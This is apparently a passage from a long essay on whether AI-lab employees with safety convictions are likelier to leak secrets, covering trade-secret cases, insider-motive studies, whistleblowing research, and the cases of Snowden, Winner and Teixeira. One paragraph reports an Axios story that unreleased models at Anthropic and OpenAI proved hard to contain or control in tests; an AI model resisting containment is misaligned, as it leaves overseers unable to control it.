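xAI sued OpenAI as well, claiming that its rival had wanted the secrets. Lin dismissed that case for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to divulge anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Part of xAI's evidence was a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work.

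OpenAI withdrew its offer to Li after the restraining order, so he never started work there. The law firm Beck Reed Riden points out the irony that this left xAI with no basis for arguing that OpenAI had used what he took. In the firm's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, Sarah Tishler adds that such use would be very hard to prove anyway. An outsider can notice when a rival starts phoning the customers on a stolen list, but can't easily tell whether a stolen file improved a language model. The harm from a theft of AI secrets may therefore stay unknown even when everyone agrees on who copied what.

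xAI made a similar allegation about a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, who it says copied source code and internal materials to a personal device before joining OpenAI. Eight xAI engineers and executives allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Under California law, a new employer does not misappropriate a trade secret merely because someone it hires possesses one, though the copying may still be a breach by the employee.

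Li's motive for the alleged copying is unclear. xAI described how OpenAI or another competitor could profit from the code, but the complaint's account of the copying includes no payment for the files, and Li had just become rich. Engineers who copy their work before changing jobs may hope to reuse it or feel that it is theirs. Ding's lawyers argued something similar to the latter, saying that his notes were meant to help him remember his work at Google.

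These cases fit the prediction that people who take weights, code and designs have commercial aims, and that fear of misuse gives safety advocates a reason not to take them. But three people is a very small sample. If a tenth of technical staff had public convictions about AI safety and stole exactly as often as everyone else, there would still be a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen thieves had such convictions.

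### Dismissals without details

Companies do not usually go to court over a leak. Most cases end with a dismissal, and the public learns much less about them.

In January 2025 Meta warned staff in a memo that it would take action against leakers, including firing them, and said it had recently parted with some employees for leaking. The memo itself then leaked to The Verge (Fortune, 2025). The following month a spokesperson told Quartz that Meta had fired roughly 20 people after an investigation into employees sharing confidential information outside the company, and that it expected to fire more. Meta did not disclose what they had shared or with whom.

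Meta's spokesperson said that leaking was against policy "no matter the intent". This is a sensible rule for an employer because managers don't have to judge anyone's motives, but it also means that the company has no need to find out why people leaked. Meta had just ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and cut back its diversity programmes, and some employees who objected on moral grounds may have leaked for that reason. Others may have enjoyed knowing a reporter or been careless with a friend. The leaks may have had nothing to do with AI, which is only part of Meta's business.

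Meta had about 74,000 employees at the time, so it dismissed roughly one in 3,700. This is a rare figure for the share of a technology company's staff caught leaking. The share who leaked was certainly higher, because the figure covers a single investigation and someone still leaked Meta's own warning to the press.

OpenAI has dismissed at least one person over a breach with a selfish motive. Wired reported in February 2026 that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, where people bet on events such as the date of a product launch. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the bets. Someone who bets on a launch date they know from work misuses confidential information without sharing a document, and other traders can infer something from the change in price.

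That dismissal came between OpenAI's two rounds of dismissals of safety researchers. The company has therefore accused people of mishandling secrets both in cases where the motive could have been conviction and in cases where it was money. It has made too few cases public to compare the two groups, and it may have dismissed other people without the press learning of it.

### What anonymous sources reveal about themselves

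On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal ones had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

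This story is incomplete evidence that people who fear AI leak confidential information. The sources were presumably either afraid themselves or close to colleagues who were, and the subject was one that a safety advocate would want the public to hear about, but the argument from these facts has several gaps.

Employees can be worried about AI without having said so publicly. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 100 have published warnings about AI and another 400 are just as worried but have never written about it. If all 500 are equally likely to talk to a reporter, four out of five sources for a story about staff fears will have no public record of concern. Screening out everyone who had published warnings would have prevented only a fifth of the conversations.

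The subject of a story partly determines who its sources are. A reporter who asks about fear of AI will find frightened people. To learn whether people who fear AI leak more, researchers would need to count leaks on every subject, including unreleased products, finances, reorganisations and executives' quarrels. Technology reporters frequently publish stories based on such leaks, and few of these stories concern safety.

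The sources may also have had other reasons to talk. An employee who wants stricter laws might hope to influence Congress, where both parties had been discussing AI since the midterm elections. One who owns shares might not mind readers learning that the company has astonishing unreleased models. Someone who lost an argument about releases could be trying to reopen it. Companies also sometimes authorise staff to speak to reporters anonymously, which is not a leak. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

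Some parts of the report are also less secret than others. An employee who tells a journalist "I'm frightened" reveals an opinion, and staff at Anthropic had said much the same under their own names in September. The statement that unreleased models had been hard to contain in tests is more likely to be confidential, though a source could have said this in general terms without disclosing a result that the company had a right to keep secret.

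Several people described internal worries to Axios on condition of anonymity while others were voicing similar worries openly. This counts a little against the idea that freedom to speak removes the wish to talk to reporters. The evidence is weak because the two groups may have been different people with different things to lose. The same uncertainty applies to whoever gave *The Information* details of OpenAI's Astra model and to the people who gave Vox the company's exit agreements.

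### What studies of known insiders found

Researchers who study insiders in government and industry have more cases to work with, and in most of them they know who did it.

The *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013) examined more than 120 cases from the public and private sectors. It was produced by the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which then advised British organisations on security. The study defined an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes, which covers much more than leaking. Disclosure of sensitive information made up 47% of the cases, and 42% were what the study called process corruption, in which someone improperly altered an internal procedure or system for their own ends. The rest included sabotage and helping outsiders get in.

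The researchers assigned each case a primary motive:

| Primary motive | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Financial gain | 47% |
| Ideology | 20% |
| Desire for recognition | 14% |
| Loyalty to friends, family or country | 14% |
| Revenge | 6% |

Ideology is a distant second to money in this table, but the table combines all kinds of insider act. The researchers found that financial gain was linked mainly to process corruption and to giving outsiders access to assets, while ideology and the desire for recognition were linked mainly to unauthorised disclosure. Ideology must therefore account for more than 20% of the disclosures. If every ideological case was a disclosure, its share would be about 43%. This is the best support in the British data for employers' worries about staff with strong convictions, and it is consistent with the AI cases, where commercial motives seem to go with copied designs.

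The study suggests limits to what a hiring manager could do to prevent insider acts. In 76% of the cases, the insider decided to act after joining the organisation and without being recruited, and in only 6% had the insider joined intending to abuse their access. The study also linked insider acts to weaknesses in the employers' security and management. If most insiders form the intention on the job, a grievance or an unlocked system there must often matter as much as the beliefs they arrived with.

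In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), Katherine Herbig of the Defense Department's Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) used published sources to study 209 Americans. She compared those who began spying between 1947 and 1979, in the 1980s, and between 1990 and 2015.

Over that time money became a less important motive, and divided loyalties, meaning allegiance to another country or cause, became a more important one. In an earlier report in the series, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), Herbig found that 80% of those who had started spying since 1990 received no payment, and that divided loyalties were the only motive for more than half. Some unpaid spies wanted money but were caught before they received any, though the change is too large for that to explain all of it. The later spies were also more likely to be naturalised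 citizens and to have ties abroad.

Herbig's 2017 report treats leaks as one of five types of espionage, along with classic spying, acting as a foreign government's agent, breaking export controls and economic espionage. The grouping makes legal sense, because American prosecutors use the espionage statutes against people who give classified documents to the press, but it is less helpful for understanding motive. Someone who sells codes to Moscow intends them for one government and wants nobody else to know, whereas Edward Snowden wanted the public to read what he took. If a total for espionage includes both, a rise in spying motivated by loyalty could come from foreign attachments, conscience or both. An AI lab would need to know which, because a researcher who fears AI has no particular reason to favour a foreign state.

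Both studies also end before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and neither has a category for people who think their employer's product could kill everyone. "Ideology" in the British study could describe either a political extremist or a conscientious objector.

### From the motives of offenders to the risk of a breach

To judge the risk of hiring someone with strong convictions, a manager needs to know what share of people with such convictions offend. The British figure is the share of offenders who acted from ideology. Even if every motive were counted correctly, a manager could not work out the risk from that figure alone, because the risk also depends on how many people have strong convictions.

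Suppose a hypothetical organisation of 10,000 people has ten insider cases, two of them ideological, the same proportion as in the British data. In this example, for simplicity, people with strong convictions commit only the ideological ones.

| People with strong convictions | Their rate | Everyone else's rate | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 0.08% | About 12 |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
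| 5,000 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 0.25 |

Neither the British researchers nor Herbig measured how common strong convictions were among employees who did nothing wrong, so nobody can calculate a risk ratio from their figures. Depending on how common they were, the same 20% could mean that people with strong convictions were twelve times as likely as their colleagues to commit a breach, or only a quarter as likely. At an AI lab where much of the staff worries about catastrophe, worried people could commit a fifth of the breaches and still be less likely than their colleagues to commit one.

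Differences in detection also skew the counts. Suppose 100 employees secretly copy files for commercial reasons and 20 leak documents out of principle. If employers discover 10% of the copying but identify half of the leakers, the database will contain ten of each. Ideology will appear to explain half of the cases when it explains a sixth. The bias could also run the other way, because an employer who learns of a leak from a newspaper may never identify a careful source, while a clumsy thief leaves a trail of downloads.

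Motives are also hard to classify. An analyst has to assign one after the event, using statements from the offender, the employer and the prosecutors, all of whom have reasons to slant their accounts. A leaker who was angry about a missed promotion may claim to have acted in the public interest, and a prosecutor may emphasize greed because a jury finds it easier to condemn. In January 2026, for example, an analyst could have classified Ding's motive as either financial gain or loyalty to a country and cited a jury's verdict in support. In August the judge removed most of the support for loyalty to a country.

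People can also have several motives at once or acquire new ones over time. A researcher might first be alarmed by a test result, then humiliated when a manager ignores it, then flattered by a reporter's attention. In a study that allows one primary motive per case, analysts would have to choose among ideology, revenge and recognition, and two careful analysts might well disagree.

### The AI cases by motive

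In the table, "motive" means a motive that an accuser alleged or that the circumstances suggest. For comparison, the table includes the five safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed.

| Case | Motive | Recipient | Material | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Greed; his own start-up | Nobody, on the trial evidence | Chip and supercomputer designs | Established; under appeal |
| Li, xAI | Commercial; he was about to join a rival | None shown | Source code | Alleged; he denies wrongdoing |
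| Fraiture, xAI | Commercial; he was about to join a rival | None shown | Source code and internal materials | Alleged |
| About 20 Meta employees, 2025 | Not stated | Outsiders whom Meta did not name | Not disclosed | Alleged |
| OpenAI employee, 2026 | Betting profits | Prediction markets | Not disclosed | Alleged |
| Sources for Vox, 2024 | Unknown; money or principle | A reporter | Exit agreements and an internal message | Leak established; duty of secrecy doubtful for the agreements |
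| Source for the Astra article, 2026 | Unknown | Reporters | Design of an unreleased model | Source unknown |
| Sources for Axios, 2026 | Unknown; possibly fear of AI | Reporters | Staff fears; behaviour of unreleased models | Sources unknown; may not all be breaches |
| Five OpenAI safety researchers, 2024 and 2026 | Not stated by OpenAI | Outside researchers, in some of the allegations | Mostly undisclosed | Alleged; four dispute it |

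## Studies of moral conviction, loyalty and whistleblowing

Databases of known insiders leave out people who felt just as strongly but disclosed nothing. Psychologists can avoid this problem by measuring the values of everyone in a group and then recording who speaks up or breaks a rule. But they have mostly studied students, online workers and civil servants rather than AI researchers, and they have mostly measured whistleblowing, which does not always breach confidentiality.

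### Rulings that offend a moral conviction

If fear of AI makes employees defy their employers, moral conviction should weaken deference to authority. Mullen and Nadler (2008) give theoretical reasons to expect this in *Moral spillovers*. People treat their moral beliefs as facts that hold for everyone, so someone who thinks abortion is wrong will still think so after an authority permits it. People with no moral stake in a decision tend to accept it if the procedure was fair, but those with a strong moral stake look at the outcome and may take a decision they think is wrong as a sign that the authority is not legitimate.

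In 2009, Skitka, Bauman and Lytle studied how Americans responded when the US Supreme Court upheld an Oregon law that lets doctors help terminally ill patients to die. A later paper, *Moral and religious convictions*, reports that people's moral convictions about assisted suicide predicted whether they accepted the ruling. The Court gained legitimacy among those who morally supported legalisation and lost legitimacy among those who morally opposed it. In the same sample, people with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less to decide it correctly, while people with stronger religious convictions trusted the Court more. Strong convictions therefore do not always go with distrust of authority.

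A researcher who believes that releasing a dangerous model is gravely wrong might similarly distrust managers before they have decided anything, and a careful review process might not change that. But people whose side won in court thought more highly of the Court afterwards, so the same conviction could make someone more loyal to a lab whose decisions they approve of. The survey also measured opinions, which people could give without risk, and none of the respondents had a contract with the Supreme Court or knew its confidential information.

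Mullen and Nadler looked at behaviour, by checking whether students returned borrowed pens. They gave 137 undergraduates a newspaper article about a doctor on trial for an allegedly unlawful late-term abortion. Some students read that the jury convicted the doctor and others that it acquitted. A week earlier, the students had answered questions that showed who supported legal abortion as a matter of moral conviction. (The researchers left out 20 students with strong convictions against abortion because there were too few to analyse.) At the end, the students had to put their pens in a box. The researchers had numbered the pens in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they could tell which ones were missing.

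After reading about a guilty verdict, 25% of the students with pro-choice moral convictions kept the pen, compared with 4% of those without. After reading about an acquittal, none of the students with those convictions kept it, compared with 15% of the others. The fairness of the trial made no significant difference.

The first of these results is weaker than it looks. The published percentages and test statistics imply that three of the 12 students in one group kept the pen, as did one of the 28 in the other. If moral conviction had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

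In a second experiment, the researchers asked 108 adults to write about someone else's immoral act, a time when they were angry and frustrated, or a typical Tuesday. The participants then tossed a coin in private and reported the result, knowing that tails gave them a chance to earn up to $2 extra. Of those who had written about an immoral act, 76% reported tails, compared with 63% of the frustration group and about 60% of the Tuesday group. Mullen and Nadler concluded that thinking about a moral violation makes people cheat, because only the 76% was significantly different from the 50% expected from honest reporting. Comparing the groups with each other is more informative, and it gives much weaker evidence. If the essay topics made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 76% and 60% would appear about one time in five.

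There is some evidence of similar effects outside laboratory experiments. *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers* (2024) cites research by Gulino and Masera finding that local corruption scandals made supermarket customers more likely to steal. The paper adds that it is unclear when one broken norm leads people to break others.

Even if the effect is real, it predicts petty rule-breaking by people who expect to get away with it. An engineer who is disgusted by a release decision might start to ignore the travel policy. Sending a reporter a test result is very different, because it could end the engineer's career and has a purpose that keeping a pen lacks. The experiments also suggest that conviction matters mainly when the authority offends it, and a hiring manager cannot tell from an applicant's old essays what grievances they will have later.

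### Loyalty to whom?

Reporting a colleague may be fair to outsiders but disloyal to the colleague. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) tested whether people who value fairness over loyalty are more willing to report a colleague. The researchers ran five studies on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, with between 83 and 157 participants in each.

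In the first study, people rated how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a close friend and a family member for seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people in willingness to report.

To change people's priorities, the researchers then asked some participants to write short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, and others to argue the reverse. On a seven-point scale of willingness to report, the fairness writers averaged 4.98 and the loyalty writers 4.47. In a repeat that presented the essays and the questions as separate studies, the averages were 4.67 and 4.30, a smaller difference in the same direction. The effect was largest for reporting friends and relatives, and almost absent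 for reporting strangers. These results suggest that when an employee thinks a lab is acting dangerously, loyalty would matter much more if reporting it meant accusing a close teammate than if it meant accusing an executive they barely know.

In another of the studies, people recalled an occasion when they could have reported someone. Those who had done so said that fairness drove the decision more than loyalty, and those who had kept quiet said the opposite. This fits the theory, but participants may have come up with these reasons afterwards to justify what they did.

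The final study came closest to real whistleblowing. Participants wrote about fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw poor work that a previous participant had supposedly done. The researchers asked whether that person had broken the rules and whether to block them from future studies. Participants who wrote about fairness were more inclined to report the worker, scoring 4.36 out of 7, against 3.72 for those who wrote about loyalty. But the researchers had invited the report, the offender was a stranger, and reporting carried no risk. Most insiders who disclose wrongdoing have none of these advantages. In a *New York Times* article, Waytz and colleagues cautioned that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak confidential information.

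However, in an experiment by Hildreth and colleagues, reminding people of their loyalty to a group made them more willing to report unethical behaviour in it, perhaps because they wanted to protect the group from harm. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, such as loyalty to a small group and to a larger one that includes it.

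That describes many safety researchers fairly well. They may feel loyal to their team, the company, friends at other labs and humanity, and these loyalties can conflict. Their essays on AI risk are good evidence that they care about humanity, but we can infer little from them about how much they would mind betraying a teammate.

### What federal employees reported

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019), the largest study, analysed a 2010 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects fair treatment in the federal workforce. The board sent a questionnaire to 71,970 federal employees, and 42,020 answered. In the previous year, 3,770 of them had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their own agency or had obtained direct evidence of it. Of these, 1,764 reported it to someone with authority to act, such as a supervisor,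 and 1,312 did not report it. Most of the rest had told only friends, family or co-workers, and the researchers left them out.

Dungan and colleagues grouped the survey's questions into 14 factors and tested which predicted reporting. The factor they called concern for others had the largest effect. People scored highly on it if they agreed with statements such as "Meaningful public service is important to me" or said they would defend other people's rights even if it meant ridicule. Each extra point on its five-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 1.32. About 57% of the employees in this analysis reported what they saw, so a score one point higher would correspond to about a 64% chance of reporting.

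Loyalty had a smaller effect in the opposite direction. One more point on its four-point scale multiplied the odds of reporting by 0.88, which would lower the figure from 57% to about 54%. When the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was, concern for others still clearly predicted reporting, but loyalty's effect became too uncertain to rely on.

This is better evidence than the online experiments, because these people described something they had done at work, often at some risk. But the employees answered after the event, so those who had reported may have described themselves as caring in order to make sense of what they did. The loyalty questions asked whether worries such as seeming disloyal would affect a decision to report, so the answers were almost certain to show some connection with reporting. The scale for concern for others included willingness to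 make "enormous sacrifices for the good of the agency", which sounds more like devotion to the agency than a reason to report wrongdoing there.

To reduce the first problem, the researchers asked 150 online workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty again predicted willingness to report, and none of the other 12 factors did. But this time the whistleblowing was hypothetical.

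The wrongdoing was also very different from what worries AI safety researchers. In 60% of cases the most serious problem was waste, such as a badly managed programme, and only 4% involved a danger to public health or safety. A civil servant who finds a fraudulent invoice usually knows it is wrong, while a researcher who thinks a model's strange test results foreshadow a disaster may be unsure whether anything is wrong. In the federal survey, people who worried about lacking proof, or about whether a problem was serious enough, were less likely to report. Strong conviction could remove that doubt, but ambiguous evidence would leave many worried employees silent.

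### What people say they would do and what they do

Asking people whether they would blow the whistle is much easier than finding people who have. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to people's intention to blow the whistle than to whether they had done so. If this holds for moral values, experiments with hypothetical offences will overstate how strongly those values predict actual whistleblowing.

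The federal survey measured both what employees said they would do and what they had done when they saw wrongdoing, and some of the predictors differed. Employees who feared retaliation said they would be less likely to report wrongdoing, but this fear did not predict whether employees had actually reported it. Doubts about the evidence did not predict what employees said they would do, but did predict silence among those who had seen wrongdoing. Dungan and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people who scored higher on tests of moral reasoning said they were more willing to blow the whistle, while a field experiment on actual decisions found the opposite.

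Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and a colleague studied this gap in a 2012 experiment. An experimenter asked 149 Dutch students to help him recruit other students for a plainly dangerous study. Of the 149, 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported him to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, only 4% predicted that they would comply.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, ran a similar experiment with 600 students in Italy. The experimenter told each student that volunteers in his earlier research had suffered anxiety, depression and hallucinations after 24 hours of sensory deprivation, and that he had not let some of them leave. He now wanted to keep people isolated for 72 hours. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic advertisement for the university newspaper without mentioning the risks. The researchers varied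 the circumstances, with 100 students in each version.

| Situation | Students who refused |
|---|---|
| Only imagined the request | 86% said they would |
| Saw two other students refuse in the same room | 76% |
| Also had to attend a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Had just refused a different unethical request | 42% |
| Heard that an earlier student had refused | 26% |
| Faced the request alone | 21% |

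Students who scored lower on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which includes submission to established authority, refused more often, but the effect was modest. The researchers estimated that a student who scored about ten points below average, a fairly large difference on this scale, would refuse about 28% of the time when alone, compared with 21% for an average scorer. Seeing two other people refuse raised the refusal rate to 76%.

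Some of the refusals had little to do with principle. One student thought the sensory deprivation research was valuable and refused only to get out of the meetings. Two others said they would have written the advertisement if the other students had not objected.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo warn that the 86% may be inflated, because the question "What would you do?" hints that something is wrong. Some students may also have complied because they saw writing the advertisement as a favour to a likeable researcher. Still, the gap is so large that a lab should give little weight to what applicants say they would do in a crisis, whether they promise never to leak or have written that leaking is sometimes a duty.

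The experiment may also bear on how resignations affect the people who stay. Hearing about an absent student's refusal made no clear difference, but sitting beside two people who refused made a very large difference. An employee might therefore respond more to two teammates openly refusing a task than to a stranger's resignation letter on X. However, refusal was the only form of dissent open to the students. Watching colleagues refuse in public may do nothing to encourage leaking, which people do alone and in secret.

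*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) objects that researchers often repeat, without testing it, the claim that intentions do not predict whistleblowing, and that they had made little progress on the question since the 2005 meta-analysis. The complaint is fair, because a weaker relationship does not mean there is none, and concern for others predicted both intention and action in the federal survey.

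Studies of personality give similarly mixed results. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer, Thielmann and Gollwitzer, 2024) compares several of them. Honesty-humility, a trait that includes sincerity and fair-mindedness, correlated at 0.30 with whistleblowing in an economic game but at only 0.02 in the Dutch experiment. People who recalled blowing the whistle in real life tended to be more extraverted, but no more agreeable or conscientious than others. Fischer and colleagues attribute the mixed results to weak theory, small samples and different ways of measuring whistleblowing. In the Dutch experiment, for example, only about 14 students reported the experimenter, so a moderate difference in personality could easily have gone undetected.

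### Inside the organisation or outside it

Whom an employee tells matters more to a lab than whether they speak up. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was an internal report. A company that treats such reports as disloyal may no longer hear about problems before outsiders do.

Among the 1,764 federal whistleblowers, very few went outside their agency without also reporting the problem inside it:

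| Where they reported | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agency only | 1,405 | 80% |
| Both inside and outside | 272 | 15% |
| Outside the agency only | 87 | 5% |

The survey analysis does not show which report came first for the 272 people who reported both inside and outside. Its "outside" category includes union representatives, law enforcement, members of Congress, government watchdogs, advocacy groups and the news media, and Dungan and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the media. Even if all 359 people who went outside had called a reporter, they would have been fewer than one in ten of those who saw wrongdoing. The number who did so was probably far smaller, and many of the other outside reports would have been lawful.

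Employees who reported wrongdoing were more likely to keep their reports inside their agency if they thought it was fair, or if it had taught them how to report and what rights they would have. These were the only factors that clearly predicted the choice of channel, and their effects were small. One extra point on the five-point fairness scale would raise the share who reported only internally from 80% to about 82%. An extra point on both fairness and education would raise it to about 84%.

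Some of this may be reverse causation. An employee who reported a problem to a supervisor, got no answer and then wrote to Congress would have good reason to call the agency unfair in the survey. Such cases would still suggest that the employer's response affects where people go next, but not that a general reputation for fairness keeps reports internal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what employees thought of the agency before they reported anything, and what happened to their first report.

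The researchers found no clear link between concern for others and whether whistleblowers reported internally or externally. The estimate pointed slightly towards external reporting, but it was too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect.

Many people who see wrongdoing never report it. Fischer and colleagues cite a survey at a military base in which only 26% of those who saw wrongdoing reported it, and one in the Australian public sector in which 39% did. These figures are lower than the 57% in the federal analysis partly because that analysis left out people who told only friends or colleagues. Counting those people as non-reporters lowers the federal figure to 48%. An AI lab that hires people to find dangerous behaviour in its models has reason to worry about employees not reporting problems, as well as about leaks.

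The Psychologist, summarising research by Miceli and colleagues, recommends that employers encourage staff to speak up by teaching them what counts as enough evidence, discouraging co-workers from dismissing a colleague's concerns, and convincing employees that they have the influence to change things. The advice about evidence seems especially useful at an AI lab, where nobody has long experience of what a dangerous test result looks like. A written list of results that staff must always report would help a hesitant engineer and give a very worried one a reason to use the official channel first.

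### From whistleblowing to breaches

None of these researchers counted confidentiality breaches. In the federal survey, whistleblowing could mean telling a supervisor about a wasteful contract, which any employer should welcome. Leaking documents about a legal and well-run programme out of principled opposition to it would not have counted.

The survey can still give a rough idea of how much moral concern might affect disclosures outside an organisation. In the main analysis, about 12% of employees who had seen wrongdoing reported it outside their agency. An employee who scored one point higher on concern for others would be more likely to report it at all, and perhaps slightly more likely to report it outside the agency. Combining the researchers' best estimates of these two effects raises the figure to about 14%, a risk ratio of roughly 1.2. For an employee who scored two points higher,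 the ratio would be about 1.5.

These ratios could be too high or too low for an AI lab. They cover all outside reports, including lawful ones to the police or Congress, so they would overstate the effect on breaches if concerned people mostly chose lawful routes. They could also understate it, because few civil servants who care about public service would sacrifice a career over waste, while someone who thinks their employer may cause human extinction has a much stronger reason to act.

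Opportunity may matter more than conviction or loyalty. About nine in ten federal employees in the survey had seen no wrongdoing in the past year, so they had nothing to report. Safety researchers look for problems as part of their job, so they may make more disclosures than other engineers even if their convictions have no effect. Some of them also talk often with outsiders, which gives them more chances to disclose something by accident.

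The studies suggest that moral concern makes people somewhat more likely to speak up, but only weakly predicts whether they will take their concerns outside their organization. In laboratory experiments, changes in the situation had much larger effects than differences in attitude. There is modest evidence that fair employers lead people to report concerns internally, but it comes from a survey that cannot separate cause from effect.

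The hiring manager also reads an applicant's essays years before any possible breach, but nearly all of these researchers measured people's values on the same day as their willingness to report, or after they had reported something. In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) wrote that they knew of no study that had measured people first and then waited to see who became a whistleblower.

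## What earlier leakers had said in public

No study has followed employees over time, so the best evidence comes from the earlier statements of well-documented leakers and spies, which reporters, historians or investigators later found. Many of these cases come from intelligence agencies or the atomic bomb project, because governments investigate such cases thoroughly and much of the evidence eventually becomes public. Readers today know that these people went on to leak or spy, so the fair test is what a hiring manager would have concluded from their statements at the time.

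### Edward Snowden condemned leakers

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing top-secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken while working as a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government.

In January 2009, four years before his own leaks, Snowden was 25 and posted to Geneva with the CIA. When the *New York Times* reported on a covert programme to undermine Iran's nuclear infrastructure, he attacked the newspaper in an online chat for printing classified information. He compared it to WikiLeaks and wrote that its anonymous sources should be shot in the groin, according to The Day's *Snowden voiced contempt for leakers in newly disclosed chat logs from 2009*.

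These remarks would have reassured almost any employer, but they would have been hard to find. Snowden wrote under the name TheTrueHOOHA in a chat channel run by the technology site Ars Technica, which kept no archive of it. The site's editors pieced the logs together in 2013 from several people's copies.

He used the same name on the site's forum, where his posts stayed online. BuzzFeed News' *Edward Snowden's Online Past Revealed* counts 753 of them up to May 2012, many about IT jobs, video games, exercise and girlfriends. In one he complained that society had developed "an unquestioning obedience towards spooky types", and wondered whether government secrecy had kept people from noticing the change. This post might have worried a manager who found it, although the chat would have made him seem safe.

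Snowden's two opinions are compatible, because he had objected to the exposure of an operation against a foreign government and worried about the surveillance of ordinary people. Someone who condemns one leak may still approve of another, so an employer would learn more by asking which secrets an applicant thinks the public is entitled to know. Even Snowden's answer to that question might not have predicted what he took. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) found that most of the 1.5 million documents concerned military, defence and intelligence programmes that had nothing to do with individual privacy.

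Snowden told the *Guardian* that his disillusionment built up gradually. If so, he may have meant what he wrote in 2009, and a search of his writing at the time could not have found an opinion he did not yet hold. His case is a reason not to rely too heavily on what applicants have written about secrecy, even if that is more relevant than their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

There were also signs at work. An anonymous NSA employee told Forbes that Snowden used to wear a hoodie to the office in Hawaii that mocked the agency by showing the NSA eagle in headphones, clutching phone cables. The Daily Dot reported that his co-workers took it as irony. They had some reason to read it that way. The Los Angeles Times' *Snowden an eccentric, but hardly stood out at NSA* (2013) describes an agency so keen on technical talent that its director spoke at a hackers' conference in a T-shirt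 and jeans.

When investigators vetted Snowden for a top-secret clearance in 2005, they found derogatory information from only one person, who did not recommend giving him access. In June 2012, according to the House Intelligence Committee, he got into a heated email argument with a supervisor about software updates, copied in a senior executive and received a reprimand. He began downloading documents in bulk two weeks later.

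The committee's members thought Snowden's motives had more to do with workplace quarrels than with conscience. He and other critics rejected the report's conclusions, according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016). The committee's staff had interviewed neither him nor his co-workers. He may well have had both a grievance and a conviction. His managers knew about the quarrels, but they would have had to connect him with a pseudonym to find his forum posts.

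### Reality Winner's posts were open to anyone

Reality Winner's case gives much more support to screening applicants' posts for warning signs. She started work as an NSA contractor in Georgia in February 2017, aged 25. Prosecutors said she printed a top-secret report about Russian hacking of American voting systems and officials on 9 May (San Antonio Current's *NSA Contractor From South Texas Accused of Leaking Russia Intelligence Report*). According to court documents cited by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, she admitted mailing top-secret material to a news outlet, apparently The Intercept. She pleaded guilty in 2018.

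Bynum and Clark reported in *Contractor held in leak aired views online* that she posted scathing opinions of President Trump on public accounts while she held the job. In February, after Iran's foreign minister tweeted that his country would never start a war, she replied that if Trump declared one, "we stand with you!" The document she leaked fitted her opinions, since it concerned Russian interference in the election Trump had won.

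The results of a search of Reality Winner's social media would have depended on when and where someone looked. South Carolina Public Radio (2017) found that her Twitter account, under the name Sara Winners, was almost entirely political but showed no posts before October 2016. Her Instagram account was mostly about yoga, CrossFit, vegetarian food and her pets. An investigator who checked the Twitter account while she was still in the Air Force might have found it empty.

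Her opinions were also very common. Nearly 66 million Americans voted for Trump's opponent in November 2016, and presumably many of them held security clearances, but very few leaked anything. A manager who read Winner's posts would have learned that she disliked the president and cared about pipelines, policing and the climate, but could not have told from them that she would leak when colleagues with the same views would not.

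The agency could identify Winner without considering her opinions. After learning that a news outlet had the report, it checked who had printed it and found six people, including her, according to Fortune (2017).

### Jack Teixeira had no obvious cause

Jack Teixeira was a 20-year-old airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who did computer work for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. He posted hundreds of classified documents to a group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He boasted there about what he had seen and told the group he was sharing less than half of what was available, according to WKNO (2023). He seems to have wanted to impress his friends. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

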